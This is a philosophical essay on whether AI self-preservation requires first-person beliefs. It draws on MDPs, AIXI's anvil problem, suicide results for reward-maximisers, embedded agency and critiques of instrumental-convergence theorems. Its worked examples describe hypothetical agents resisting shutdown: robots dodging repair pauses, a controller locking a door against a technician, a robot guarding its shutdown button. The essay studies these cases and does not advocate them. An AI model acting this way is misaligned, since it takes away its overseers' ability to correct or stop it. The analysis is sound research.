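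The modeller can put the boundary between agent and environment in different places. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, muscle twitches, the turning forces on the tires, or choices of where to go. In the soda-can example, the agent is only the part of the control system that chooses between searching, waiting and recharging. The battery, wheels and gripper are part of its environment.

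"Off" is therefore a condition of the environment too. In the mathematics, the agent keeps choosing actions after the battery dies, but every action leads back to "off". The modeller represents the fact that the agent runs on this battery by giving its later choices no effect.

Control doesn't require the robot to represent anything, because the right wiring is enough, as it was for Robbie. (An agent that doesn't know which body it controls is in a different position, which the next section takes up.)

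Observation works the same way as long as the information comes through the robot's own sensors. The maintenance schedule, which refers to the robot as "robot 7", works differently. To include the technician's visit, a modeller adds a transition to "off" at eleven o'clock, and has to know that "robot 7" is the machine whose actions the model lists. A robot that reads the schedule has to make this identification itself, although matching one name with another may be enough.

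### Will it still want the same thing?

In an MDP, the value of an action includes the value of the state it leads to, which is the reward the best policy will collect from there. The modeller calculates that state's value with today's reward function and assumes the agent will still follow today's policy.

Without the assumption that the robot will keep its goal, staying on can stop being useful. Suppose the robot at the white door has rewards of 0.9 for a red door, 0.6 for white and 0.3 for blue. If it stays on, it will paint the door red, so "on" is worth 0.9 and "off" only 0.6. Now suppose an engineer will reprogram the robot before it picks up the brush, and the new program always chooses blue. By the robot's current rewards, "on" is then worth only 0.3, so it does better to let the technician switch it off.

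If nobody is going to change its program, the robot doesn't need to think "I will still want red tomorrow", as long as that assumption is true. If someone might change the program, the robot needs to know that, but the belief can be impersonal. Believing "The machine at the door will paint it blue" is enough to make "off" the better choice, whether or not the robot knows which machine that is, as long as "off" switches off the right one.

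### The soda-can robot without an off state

We can easily test the effect of mortality by removing it from the model and recalculating. The soda-can robot had ten hours, and each search was equally likely to bring three cans or drain the battery. If the modeller forgets the off state, a failed search in the model brings no cans, but the robot keeps running.

Each hour of searching is now worth one and a half cans on average, compared with one for an hour of waiting. The best policy in this model is to search every hour, for an expected total of 15 cans. The real battery can still die, so a real robot that follows this policy collects just under 3 cans on average. It has one chance in 1,024 of still running at the end of the day. A robot whose model included the off state would collect 10.5 cans on average.

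So the robot's caution came from an entry in the transition function. Somebody had to put that entry there, but the robot didn't need any idea of itself to use it.

A robot could learn about its own shutdown from experience if someone kept restarting it. In the textbook's episodes, a terminal state leads to a reset, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. A learning algorithm can run through thousands of dead batteries and come to avoid them, because the programmers keep what it has learned when they reset everything else. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reserves the word "mortal" for agents that have no such reset. No reasonable amount of time or energy can bring a mortal agent back from the terminal state, so it can't learn about its own shutdown by trying it.

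### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI is an ideal agent that nobody gives a transition function. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical standard for general intelligence, and no computer could run it exactly. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes how it works:

1. In each round, AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.
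2. Its hypotheses about the environment are all the computer programs that calculate percepts from a list of actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.
3. When a percept arrives, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else.
4. It then considers the possible sequences of future actions, works out the expected reward of each under the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best one.

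AIXI interacts with the world only by sending actions and receiving percepts. Soares compares these two channels to slits in a wall. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, so none of them can contain it.

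Soares describes a smaller version with the same problem, a predictor that considers only programs running for at most t steps between observations. Checking them all takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that contains the predictor also takes more than t steps to simulate. The predictor would therefore assign "zero probability to its own existence".

In practice, AIXI could destroy itself. According to the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. AIXI can predict what the falling anvil will look like. But in every program it considers, the actions are inputs from outside, so no program describes an event in the world that changes how AIXI chooses them. The soda-can robot without an off state has the same problem for the same reason.

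The MDP agent had no representation of itself, yet it kept itself running because a modeller who knew what the robot ran on had written down the consequences of a dead battery. AIXI can predict far more, but it has to work out the consequences of the anvil from its own hypotheses, and its lack of a self-model leads it to destroy itself.

But the objection is weaker than it looks. "After the grey box in the corner is crushed, the screen stays dark and the reward is zero forever" describes a computable environment, so AIXI has a hypothesis like this. If that hypothesis has enough weight, AIXI will protect the box without representing it as its own hardware, just as people who believed in an immaterial soul still avoided falling rocks.

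It is hard to see where the weight would come from, because AIXI can't crush the box and then learn from the result. It may have seen other machines fail, but to apply the lesson it would have to connect the grey box with those machines and with its own rewards. Robbie could do this with its self-label. On Robbie's map, R is a robot like Q, and robots stop moving when a technician cuts their power. Engineers could also avoid the problem by wiring the box to lower the reward whenever something heavy comes near, just as the cheap vacuum cleaner's sensor keeps it off the stairs. AIXI would then only have to learn that heavy objects near the box lower its reward.

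The problem in Soares's "Heating Up game" is harder to patch. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open for a reward of 10. Cracking the box means reversing a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation, and a thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent's reward therefore depends on how much computation it does as well as on its actions. AIXI's hypotheses can't represent this, because in them the agent affects the environment only through its actions. An agent that had to stay cool would need some information about the machine it was running on.

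### Death as zero reward

AIXI can represent one kind of ending. A program in its set of hypotheses may produce percepts for a while and then run forever without producing another. No general method can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. For example, if the only possible next percepts are an empty corridor, with probability 0.7, and a corridor with a technician in it, with probability 0.2, then 0.1 is missing from the total.

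In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. By death they mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a death state, which it can never leave and where the reward is always zero. The reward is zero because nothing is added to the agent's total after death, not because anyone chose that value.

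From this they derive two results about an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards can't be negative, and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

A discount rate of 0.9 shows why. One point a step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10:

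| Reward at each step while running | Reward at each step after the end | Value of continuing | Value of ending now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Continue |
| −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | End |
| −1 | −2 | −10 | −20 | Continue |

(Martin and colleagues divide such totals by the sum of the discount weights, which gives 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10 but doesn't change the signs.) The second row subtracts 2 from every reward the agent receives while running. This wouldn't change the best policy for an agent that runs forever, but an agent that can die goes from avoiding death as strongly as possible to seeking it as strongly as possible, because the death state's reward is still zero. The third row subtracts 2 from the death state as well, and the agent goes back to preserving itself. The zero payoff for "off" in the off-switch game was similarly harmless because only the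 difference between it and the plan's value mattered.

The middle row can also be described another way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests training a robot to get out of a maze quickly by giving it a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes. This robot also heads for a terminal state as quickly as it can, because every step lowers its total reward by 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent with negative rewards, but we say that the robot wants to get out and that the agent is suicidal.

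The agent's attitude to death depends on the sign of its rewards, which shows that it has no separate wish to survive. This does not show that it has no concern for itself, because a self-interested person might also prefer death to a future in which every day was worse than nothing. Martin and colleagues open their paper with a passage from Hume that makes this point.

The zero is, however, in a sense self-centred. Suppose a cleaning robot gets −1 every hour for a dirty floor and has no way to clean it. Switching itself off would leave the floor dirty but stop the −1s, so the robot does better by switching off. A robot whose goal was a clean floor would gain nothing by it. In the door example, rewards belonged to states of the world, so a white door was still worth 0.6 after the robot was off. AIXI's total includes only the rewards it receives. This is something like caring about what happens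 to oneself rather than about what happens in the world, but it follows from how the total is defined. AIXI doesn't have to represent whose rewards they are, because it receives no others.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't need an explicit representation of death to reason about it effectively, but their other theorems suggest that "effectively" is too strong. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death and one that makes the same predictions without the risk. As AIXI survives, the probability it gives the risky hypothesis falls to about 26 per cent after ten steps and about half of one per cent after fifty, even if that hypothesis is true. The only event that could count in the risky hypothesis's favour is AIXI's death, which AIXI can't learn from. An agent that avoids the danger altogether never gathers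 this misleading evidence. If one action is always safe and the other leads off a cliff, AIXI keeps choosing the safe action and still believes that the cliff might kill it.

They also suggest that negative rewards could be useful for safety, because an agent that received them might destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, before it became dangerous. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

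*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) argues that the missing probability can be interpreted as ignorance just as naturally as a chance of death. On this interpretation, some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. In one of their examples, an agent can press button 1 for a reward of 1, or button 2 for a reward of 2 with a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the weight of rewards halves at each step, always pressing button 1 is worth 1 and always pressing button 2 is worth ⅔. The standard calculation also gives ⅔ if half the hypotheses have instead stopped making predictions. The agent would avoid button 2 in either case, so the idea of death comes from the reader of the model.

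Wyeth and Hutter also generalise AIXI so that designers can choose what it values. If a history that stops is read as the agent's death, the designers must also assign a utility to such histories, deciding, for example, how bad it is to end after three steps.

### Agents inside their worlds

Several researchers have tried to model the agent as part of the world it reasons about. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list "realistic world-models" among the problems to solve in designing highly reliable agents. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and contrast them with embedded agents, which are smaller than their environment and made of the same sort of parts. An embedded agent has to reason about itself as another physical system whose parts can change. They also point out that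 a large enough environment might contain copies of the agent, in which case its inputs and outputs no longer have a well-defined location.

The most direct approach is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version they call joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence. The results are mixed. In one very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action, joint AIXI can fail to learn to predict this pattern if an adversary chooses the actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

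A more successful approach changes what the hypotheses can contain. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains that it may answer at random where any fixed answer would produce a contradiction. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can have hypotheses that describe itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but note that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power.

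Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two ideas. Their agents have hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which covers the agent as well as its environment, so what the agent does can be evidence about what other agents will do. This matters when the uniqueness assumption fails. Suppose robots 7 and 12 run the same program, and a technician wants to pause each of them for repairs. Each can comply or dodge, with these numbers of deliveries for robot 7 and robot 12:

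| | Robot 12 complies | Robot 12 dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 7 complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Robot 7 dodges | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that treats the other robot's choice as a fixed part of the environment will dodge, because dodging brings one more delivery whatever the other does. If both robots reason this way, each makes only one delivery. The table is a prisoner's dilemma, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent facing an exact copy will cooperate, since it expects the copy to do the same. Such an agent compares the three deliveries it makes if both robots accept the pause with the one it makes if both dodge, so it lets the technician pause it. Whether a robot avoids shutdown can therefore depend on whether its model allows for copies.

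To do this, Robot 7 would need to represent the copy, or at least the link between the two robots' behaviour, but it wouldn't obviously need a first-person thought. The embedded agent's hypotheses are about alternating sequences of actions and percepts, which are constructed so that the actions are always its own. So even in a theory of self-prediction, the design still fixes the agent's self-location.

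*From AGI to ASI* credits Meulemans and colleagues with solving AIXI's inability to consider itself part of its environment, but they claim less. In an appendix, they set aside the possibility that the agent or the environment might modify the agent's policy. A falling anvil that destroys the agent is such a modification, so their framework still assumes that the agent persists and does not yet answer the anvil objection.

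*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) goes further by placing the agent itself in the state. Its environment is a process that simulates the agent within a finite region of the state. The agent's actions are changes in that region like any others, and changes elsewhere in the state could in principle alter or erase the agent. Control, observation, persistence and mortality are all facts about how the region changes over time. But the laws of the process apply to every region alike, so someone has to specify which one is the agent. Soares found it hard even to define what it means for a world to embed a given algorithm. In the formal model, the modeller can mark the region from outside.

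## What changes when an agent does not know which body it controls?

Someone who opens an unfamiliar video game may see several figures and not know which one the buttons move, so they have to press buttons and watch. The robots in the shutdown models never have to do this, because their actions always move the same body. Without that guarantee, an agent has to find out which body it controls, and finding out can leave it worse off.

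### Finding oneself on the screen

Julian De Freitas and colleagues turned this task into an experiment in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). They start from the proposal that, in computational terms, having a self means representing one's body at a particular time and place and recognizing that this body is the agent. Robbie's label R would meet only the first condition, since Cappelen and Dever deny that Robbie knows which object it is.

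The experiment used several "self-finding" tasks based on simple video games, in which players had to pick themselves out of a set of candidates to play well. The 124 human players were nearly optimal. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train neural networks by trial and error, were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complex games.

In a made-up game, four identical squares are on the screen. The player controls one, and the other three are decoys that each move in a random one of four directions at every step. An optimal player can press "left" and rule out every square that went another way. Each decoy has a one in four chance of also moving left, so the chance of eliminating all three with one press is (3/4)³, or about 42 per cent. It rises to 82 per cent after two presses and 95 per cent after three.

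A player can tell which square it controls by comparing its commands with what happens next. A policy that picks a button from the current screen alone can't make this comparison. A policy also doesn't need to make it if its square always starts in the same corner during training, because "steer the square in the corner" then works every time. That rule fails once the starting position varies. This may help explain how an algorithm can master a hard game and still do badly at identifying which figure it controls, since in most games the player's figure looks the same throughout.

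*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models played grid games that 32 people had learned while in a brain scanner. The models saw each object's colour and position but not its role, so they had to discover the rules by playing. In one chain of reasoning, a model works out which coloured object it controls.

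The reasoning models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the deep reinforcement learning systems needed orders of magnitude more. People solved 75 per cent of the levels they played, and the reasoning models solved between 11 and 65 per cent. The games were different from De Freitas's, and the scores combine finding one's own figure with everything else a player has to learn. The results still show that the human advantage in 2023 was over one kind of machine learner, and that at least one newer system can find its own figure by reasoning.

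*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) sets a task that depends more directly on this skill. An agent built on a vision-language model moves through a simulated room and can't see its own body. It has to work out the body's colour from a reflection and use the answer to choose a cube. The experimenters don't label the mirror, and in some versions they add distractors or misleading text, so that they can distinguish an agent that uses the reflection from one that guesses or believes the prompt.

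### What is it worth to find out?

Suppose a controller, a program on a computer in the basement, drives one of two robots, A and B. It doesn't know which, and gives each a probability of 1/2. It gets 10 points if the robot it drives keeps running, perhaps because that robot is carrying the coffee. A technician is about to switch off A. The controller can prevent this by locking the workshop door over the building's network, which loses it 1 point and works whichever robot it drives. For a loss of 0.2 points, it can first find out which robot it drives by sending a command and checking a camera to see which one moves.

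| What the controller does | Payoff if it drives A | Payoff if it drives B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Locks the door | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Finds out, then locks the door only if it drives A | 8.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 |

The controller's best choice is to find out which body it controls. This avoids the loss of utility from the lock in half of all cases, so the controller should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 in utility to find out.

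How much the controller should give up to find out which robot it drives depends on how uncertain it is. If it is more than 80 per cent sure that it drives A, it should lock the door without checking. If it puts the probability of A below about 2 per cent, it should do nothing. In that second case, a controller that does drive A will let the technician switch its robot off, even though it wants its robot to keep running and could easily save it.

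Learning which robot it drives helps the controller only because its goal concerns that robot, whichever one it is. If the goal instead assigned a value of 10 to A continuing to run, no matter what drove it, the controller would lock the door at once and gain nothing from the camera. An agent with such a goal can protect a particular machine without knowing whether it controls that machine.

### One more hidden variable

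An ordinary MDP can't represent the controller's uncertainty about which body it controls, because the policy takes the current state as given. Researchers handle such cases with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent in a POMDP receives observations that give evidence about the state, but it doesn't see the state itself. It assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

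The modeller adds a hidden variable C to the state, with value A if the controller's output moves body A and value B if it moves body B. The controller starts with a probability of 1/2 for each value. If it sends the command "roll left" and the camera shows A rolling left while B stands still, the probability that C = A rises to 1.

The formalism needs no other addition. Any method that solves POMDPs will produce the figures in the table, and it will treat C like any other hidden variable, such as the weather. The addition also fits the constancy condition, because the controller needs a variable for its body only when the body could be a different one. The MDP left the wiring to settle which body the agent controls, but now the agent can be wrong about it.

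Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023) think this leaves out something important, which they call "centering". People center themselves when they orient themselves in an environment while representing themselves as an agent in it. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* argues that POMDPs, as ordinarily interpreted, "do not explicitly represent agent-centered problem solving", and proposes an enriched version, the ePOMDP. Zhou (2023) explains in *Reverse-engineering the Self* that an ePOMDP separates the state of the world (which objects are where) from the state of the agent (where am I?).

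This separation alone changes little in the mathematics, because a world state paired with an agent state is just a more detailed state. Adding a second layer changes more, because it lets the agent replace one ePOMDP with another when it finds it has been solving the wrong problem. In Zhou's example, a person wakes in a dark, unfamiliar room and feels around for the light switch. She finds it, sees the clock, and realises that she is late for a meeting where she has to speak. She had been working out how to get some light, and now has a different problem to solve. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* reports that people playing "centering games" have difficulty searching through possible ways to frame the problem, and that models with this second layer capture this difficulty while alternative models miss it.

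### A belief about a cable?

There is a good case that a controller that assigns a probability to C = A does not thereby have a belief about itself. The variable records where a cable leads. Suppose the controller is called C1. An engineer can also wonder whether C1's output moves A, assign that a probability of 1/2, and work out that C1 should check the camera first. She and the controller would then have the same doubt about the same cable, and her doubt is plainly not about herself.

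The case weakens if there are two controllers. Suppose that C1 drives A and C2 drives B, and that both controllers have the complete wiring diagram, which shows this, but neither knows whether it is C1 or C2. Both know where every cable goes, yet each should still give up as much as 0.5 to find out which robot it drives. They are like Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is.

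The diagram therefore doesn't include what C1 learns from the camera, which is that "the output moves A". Here "the output" identifies a cable only as the one now in use. If an engineer copied this conclusion into C2, it would become false, while "C1's output moves A" would stay true. The variable C looked impersonal in the one-controller case because there was only one output it could refer to.

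Cappelen and Dever have a reply. Both controllers could use the diagram to make the same plan, in which C1 locks the door and C2 does nothing. Each would then send both instructions to its own hardware, which carries out only instructions marked with its own name. C1 would lock the door and C2 would not, without either using the camera or needing to know which controller it is. This is how the action inventory works, and it scores higher than checking first. C1 gets 9 and C2 gets 10, an average of 9.5 against 9.3.

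The reply shows that two machines do not need this self-locating belief if somebody has labelled the hardware and the labels match the diagram, because that person has already found out which controller is which. If the labels are missing or wrong, the controllers have to use the camera to find out, and what they learn is first-personal in the sense that its truth depends on which of them has learned it.

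A controller does not necessarily need a symbol like "I". *The roots of self-awareness*, by Anderson and Perlis, adapts Perry's supermarket example to a robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. Its routine for repairing a leaking robot is to find the robot, grab it and tow it to the shop. If JP-B4 stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", the routine tries to find, grab and tow something called "I", and probably reports that it can't find it. If the programmers add a line that makes JP-B4 drive to the shop whenever the name in the sentence is "JP-B4", storing "JP-B4 is leaking oil" gets it there.

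For Anderson and Perlis, therefore, the grammar of the symbol matters less than its connection to the parts that produce action. They explain that a robot can't get this connection through ordinary identification, because to discover that an object in view is itself, it must already have a way of registering "itself". They conclude that this starting point has to be stipulated rather than discovered. For example, if a location sensor always files its readings under "JP-B4", the robot never has to work out whose location it is.

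The controller's variable works in the same way. The program doesn't pick out "the output" from among the cables in the building, because whatever it sends goes out through that one. The only unknown is where the cable leads. By Anderson and Perlis's standard, the variable probably helps the controller represent itself, though it contains no name or pronoun. The impersonal reading is right about the engineer upstairs, but it fails for a controller that has the whole diagram and still doesn't know what to do.

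Agents that share information can also be in danger if they lose track of whose it is. Anderson and Perlis imagine a team of rescue robots with access to one another's perceptions. A train is rushing towards JP-B4, while its teammate KQ-C5 has to stand still to avoid a tiger. If the robots pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, JP-B4 may stand still to avoid the tiger and the train may crush it, while KQ-C5 may run to avoid the train and the tiger may maul it.

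### The driver who can't remember

The controller only has to check once, because it remembers the answer. Self-location causes more trouble for an agent that forgets. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example.

A driver sitting in a bar plans his way home. To get there he has to take the second highway exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another, so his plan has to treat both alike.

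If he continues at each intersection with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p²:

| Probability of continuing | Value of the plan at the bar |
|---|---|
| 0 (always exit) | 0 |
| 4/9 | 32/27, or about 1.19 |
| 1/2 (toss a coin) | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 4/3, or about 1.33 |
| 1 (never exit) | 1 |

The driver's best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. Under this plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so when he comes to an intersection, it seems natural for him to assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he now decides to continue with probability p at this intersection and any later one, his expected payoff is 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p). This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for sticking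 to the plan. He wants to change his plan, although he always knew that he would reach an intersection and his preferences have not changed.

The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which the table shows is worth less at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein contrast this with problems of perfect recall, where the agent always remembers what it knew and did. In those problems, a plan is best in advance exactly when the agent never has a reason to depart from it later. So it makes no difference whether we think of the soda-can robot as following a policy it was given or choosing afresh every hour.

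The conflict disappears if the driver assumes that his choice now won't affect what he does at the other intersection. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3 whatever he does here. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, since passing the first intersection leaves him with an expected 2. The two options are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) presents this as the approach of causal decision theory, which counts only a choice's effects. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice is evidence for, and the driver's choice here is good evidence of his choice at the other intersection.

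The driver's choice thus depends on a de se belief (how likely is it that I am at the first intersection?) and on a theory of what his choice affects. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer tests such beliefs by the choices they lead to, using the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, "halfers" think she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because one in three wakings follows heads.

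In one of Conitzer's examples, choosing Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. In advance, Left is worth 2.5 and Right is worth 2. The table compares the values she would calculate on waking, and adds a version in which Left pays only 3:

| How she decides | Left pays 5 | Left pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made in advance | Left (2.5 against 2) | Right (1.5 against 2) |
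| Thirder, causal | Left (1.67 against 1.33) | Right (1 against 1.33) |
| Halfer, evidential | Left (2.5 against 2) | Right (1.5 against 2) |
| Thirder, evidential | Right (1.67 against 2.67) | Right (1 against 2.67) |
| Halfer, causal | Left (2.5 against 1) | Left (1.5 against 1) |

The evidential thirder chooses wrongly when Left pays 5 because she counts the second waking twice, once in her probability for tails and once in treating her choice as evidence of what she does at the other waking. The causal halfer chooses wrongly when Left pays 3 because she doesn't count the second waking at all. The other two combinations lead to the same choice as the plan in both versions, but Conitzer shows that the evidential halfer can also fail in games with several similar situations, because her choice in one is evidence about her choices in the others.

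*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies generalised forms of these two successful combinations as alternative solution concepts to the best advance plan. So an agent in this position does not need one particular probability to act well, because 1/2 and 1/3 can each lead to the right choice when combined with the right theory.

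An agent can also act without such a probability. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation, due to Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its members share the same interests and follow the same simple instructions, but act at different moments. For example, a robot at each of the two intersections could run the same program, so that "where am I?" becomes "which robot am I?". If the designer has worked out the plan in advance, each robot needs only a random-number generator that lets the car continue two times in three. It needs the 0.6 probability only if its program reconsiders the decision when the car arrives.

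## Do the results show that self-preservation needs no first-person attitudes?

A robot that follows a plan from its designer doesn't have to ask who or where it is. The optimal policies in the shutdown models are plans of this kind, and many of them keep the robot running. It is tempting to conclude that a machine can preserve itself without any first-person attitudes. Spelled out, this argument for the "not needed" reading has four premises:

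1. The models entail that agents with most goals avoid shutdown.
2. The models contain no de se attitudes.
3. If something follows from a model that leaves out X, it doesn't need X.
4. What follows from these models is instrumental self-preservation.

The conclusion is that instrumental self-preservation needs no de se attitudes.

### Does it matter how many agents avoid shutdown?

Critics of the theorems have mostly attacked the first premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. One, called Goal Realization, is that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals. The other, Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about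 other people, fairness and the law. An artificial agent might likewise find survival useful but care more about something else.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by counting reward functions. In his example, an agent gives shutdown a reward of 3 and no other state more than 2. Most ways of shuffling these numbers among the states would favour staying on, but this agent shuts down. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with a different arrangement. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and finds it implausible that he could easily have had these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

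In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad similarly objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks at random among the goals that fit. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one.

Tarsney defends the importance of survival with a simpler argument. His agents choose between branches of a decision tree, and a branch gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A dead agent can only do nothing. If we idealise a little, a living agent can get the same result by doing nothing, and it also has other strategies. So whatever its goals are, it can't expect to do worse by surviving. The idealisation fails if, for example, the office would replace robot 7 with a faster robot. Robot 7 then can't get the same result by staying on and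 doing nothing, and its goal of delivering coffee may favour shutdown.

The argument is also less informative when neither branch offers everything that the other does. Tarsney compares a branch where the agent can rule out one outcome with a branch where it can make one outcome more likely. With four outcomes, the first leaves the other three equally likely, and the second gives the chosen outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. If an agent gives every outcome a utility of either 1 or 0, its choice depends on how easy it is to please:

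| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney uses such cases to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. He expects power to be a better predictor for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He doesn't claim that real agents' goals are anything like random.

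These limits matter for forecasting what AI systems will do, but most of them don't affect the "not needed" argument. If only one goal in a hundred favoured avoiding shutdown, we could still ask whether an agent with that goal needed a first-person thought to act on it. We can therefore weaken the first premise from "most goals" to "some goals". Thorstad also objects that Thornley's proposal makes agents less useful, since an agent with no preference about how long it runs will pass up gains from running longer, but this doesn't affect the argument either.

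An agent may not pursue what would help realise its goal, and this gap bears on whether self-preservation needs first-person attitudes. Thorstad explains the gap by pointing to the agent's other goals. Robot 7 has only one goal, but it still fails to pursue what would help because it doesn't know that it is robot 7. Turner and colleagues' theorems about optimal policies concern which policies would serve a goal best, not whether an agent needs a de se attitude to pursue it.

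### Agents that predict their own choices

The second premise is clearly true of an MDP, which contains no attitudes at all. Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons is a harder case. As Thorstad presents it, its agents have preferences between uncertain prospects, and their own beliefs determine how uncertain the prospects are. They also plan by backward induction, comparing the actions available now by predicting what they would choose at the next step after each one.

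Imagine a robot that has made two deliveries and is near a shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, guard it or press it, and the probability that the button ends up pressed is then 0.5, 0.1 or 0.9. If the robot stays on, its total will depend on what it does next:

| What the robot predicts it will do if it stays on | Leave | Guard | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make eight more deliveries (total 10) | 6 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
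| Spoil one of its two deliveries (total 1) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The robot guards the button if it expects to act well and presses it if it doesn't. A person who reasoned like this would probably think "I will make good use of the time" or "I will ruin everything". But the robot would get the same numbers by predicting what "the machine beside the button" will do, as long as it controls that machine. Thornley doesn't have to add this condition, because the same agent makes every choice in the model.

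Tarsney's agents also have beliefs about their future, since he assumes they are certain that their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising expected utility. His calculation would come out the same if another agent with the same utilities took over after the first choice, provided that the first agent knew this. So the second premise still holds, because although these two models include beliefs about the agent, the mathematics doesn't require those beliefs to be first-personal.

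### Orbits without atoms

A model of planetary orbits treats a planet as a point with a mass, a position and a velocity. We can use it to work out the length of a year on Mars without mentioning atoms, but Mars would not exist without the atoms it is made of. So the third premise is false as it stands.

It is true, though weaker, that once there is a machine that carries out the optimal policy, its avoidance of shutdown doesn't depend on whether it has de se attitudes. Similarly, once there is a planet, its orbit doesn't depend on whether it is made of atoms. If there could be a planet made of continuous matter, with no atoms, it would follow the same orbit as an ordinary planet with the same mass, position and velocity.

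The model leaves open whether any machine could carry out the optimal policy without first-person (de se) attitudes. Robots might need such attitudes even though the model omits them, just as planets are made of atoms even though a model of their orbits omits atoms. Someone who thinks the attitudes are not needed could point to a machine that lacks them, such as a cheap vacuum cleaner that reverses at the top of the stairs. The vacuum cleaner would then be the evidence, and the theorems would add only that staying on is the best policy for many different goals.

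### A policy on a timer

The soda-can robot's best policy fits in a table with ten rows, one for each number of hours left. Nine rows contain "wait" and the last contains "search". A kitchen timer wired to the robot's motors could carry out this policy without any beliefs about batteries or desire for cans.

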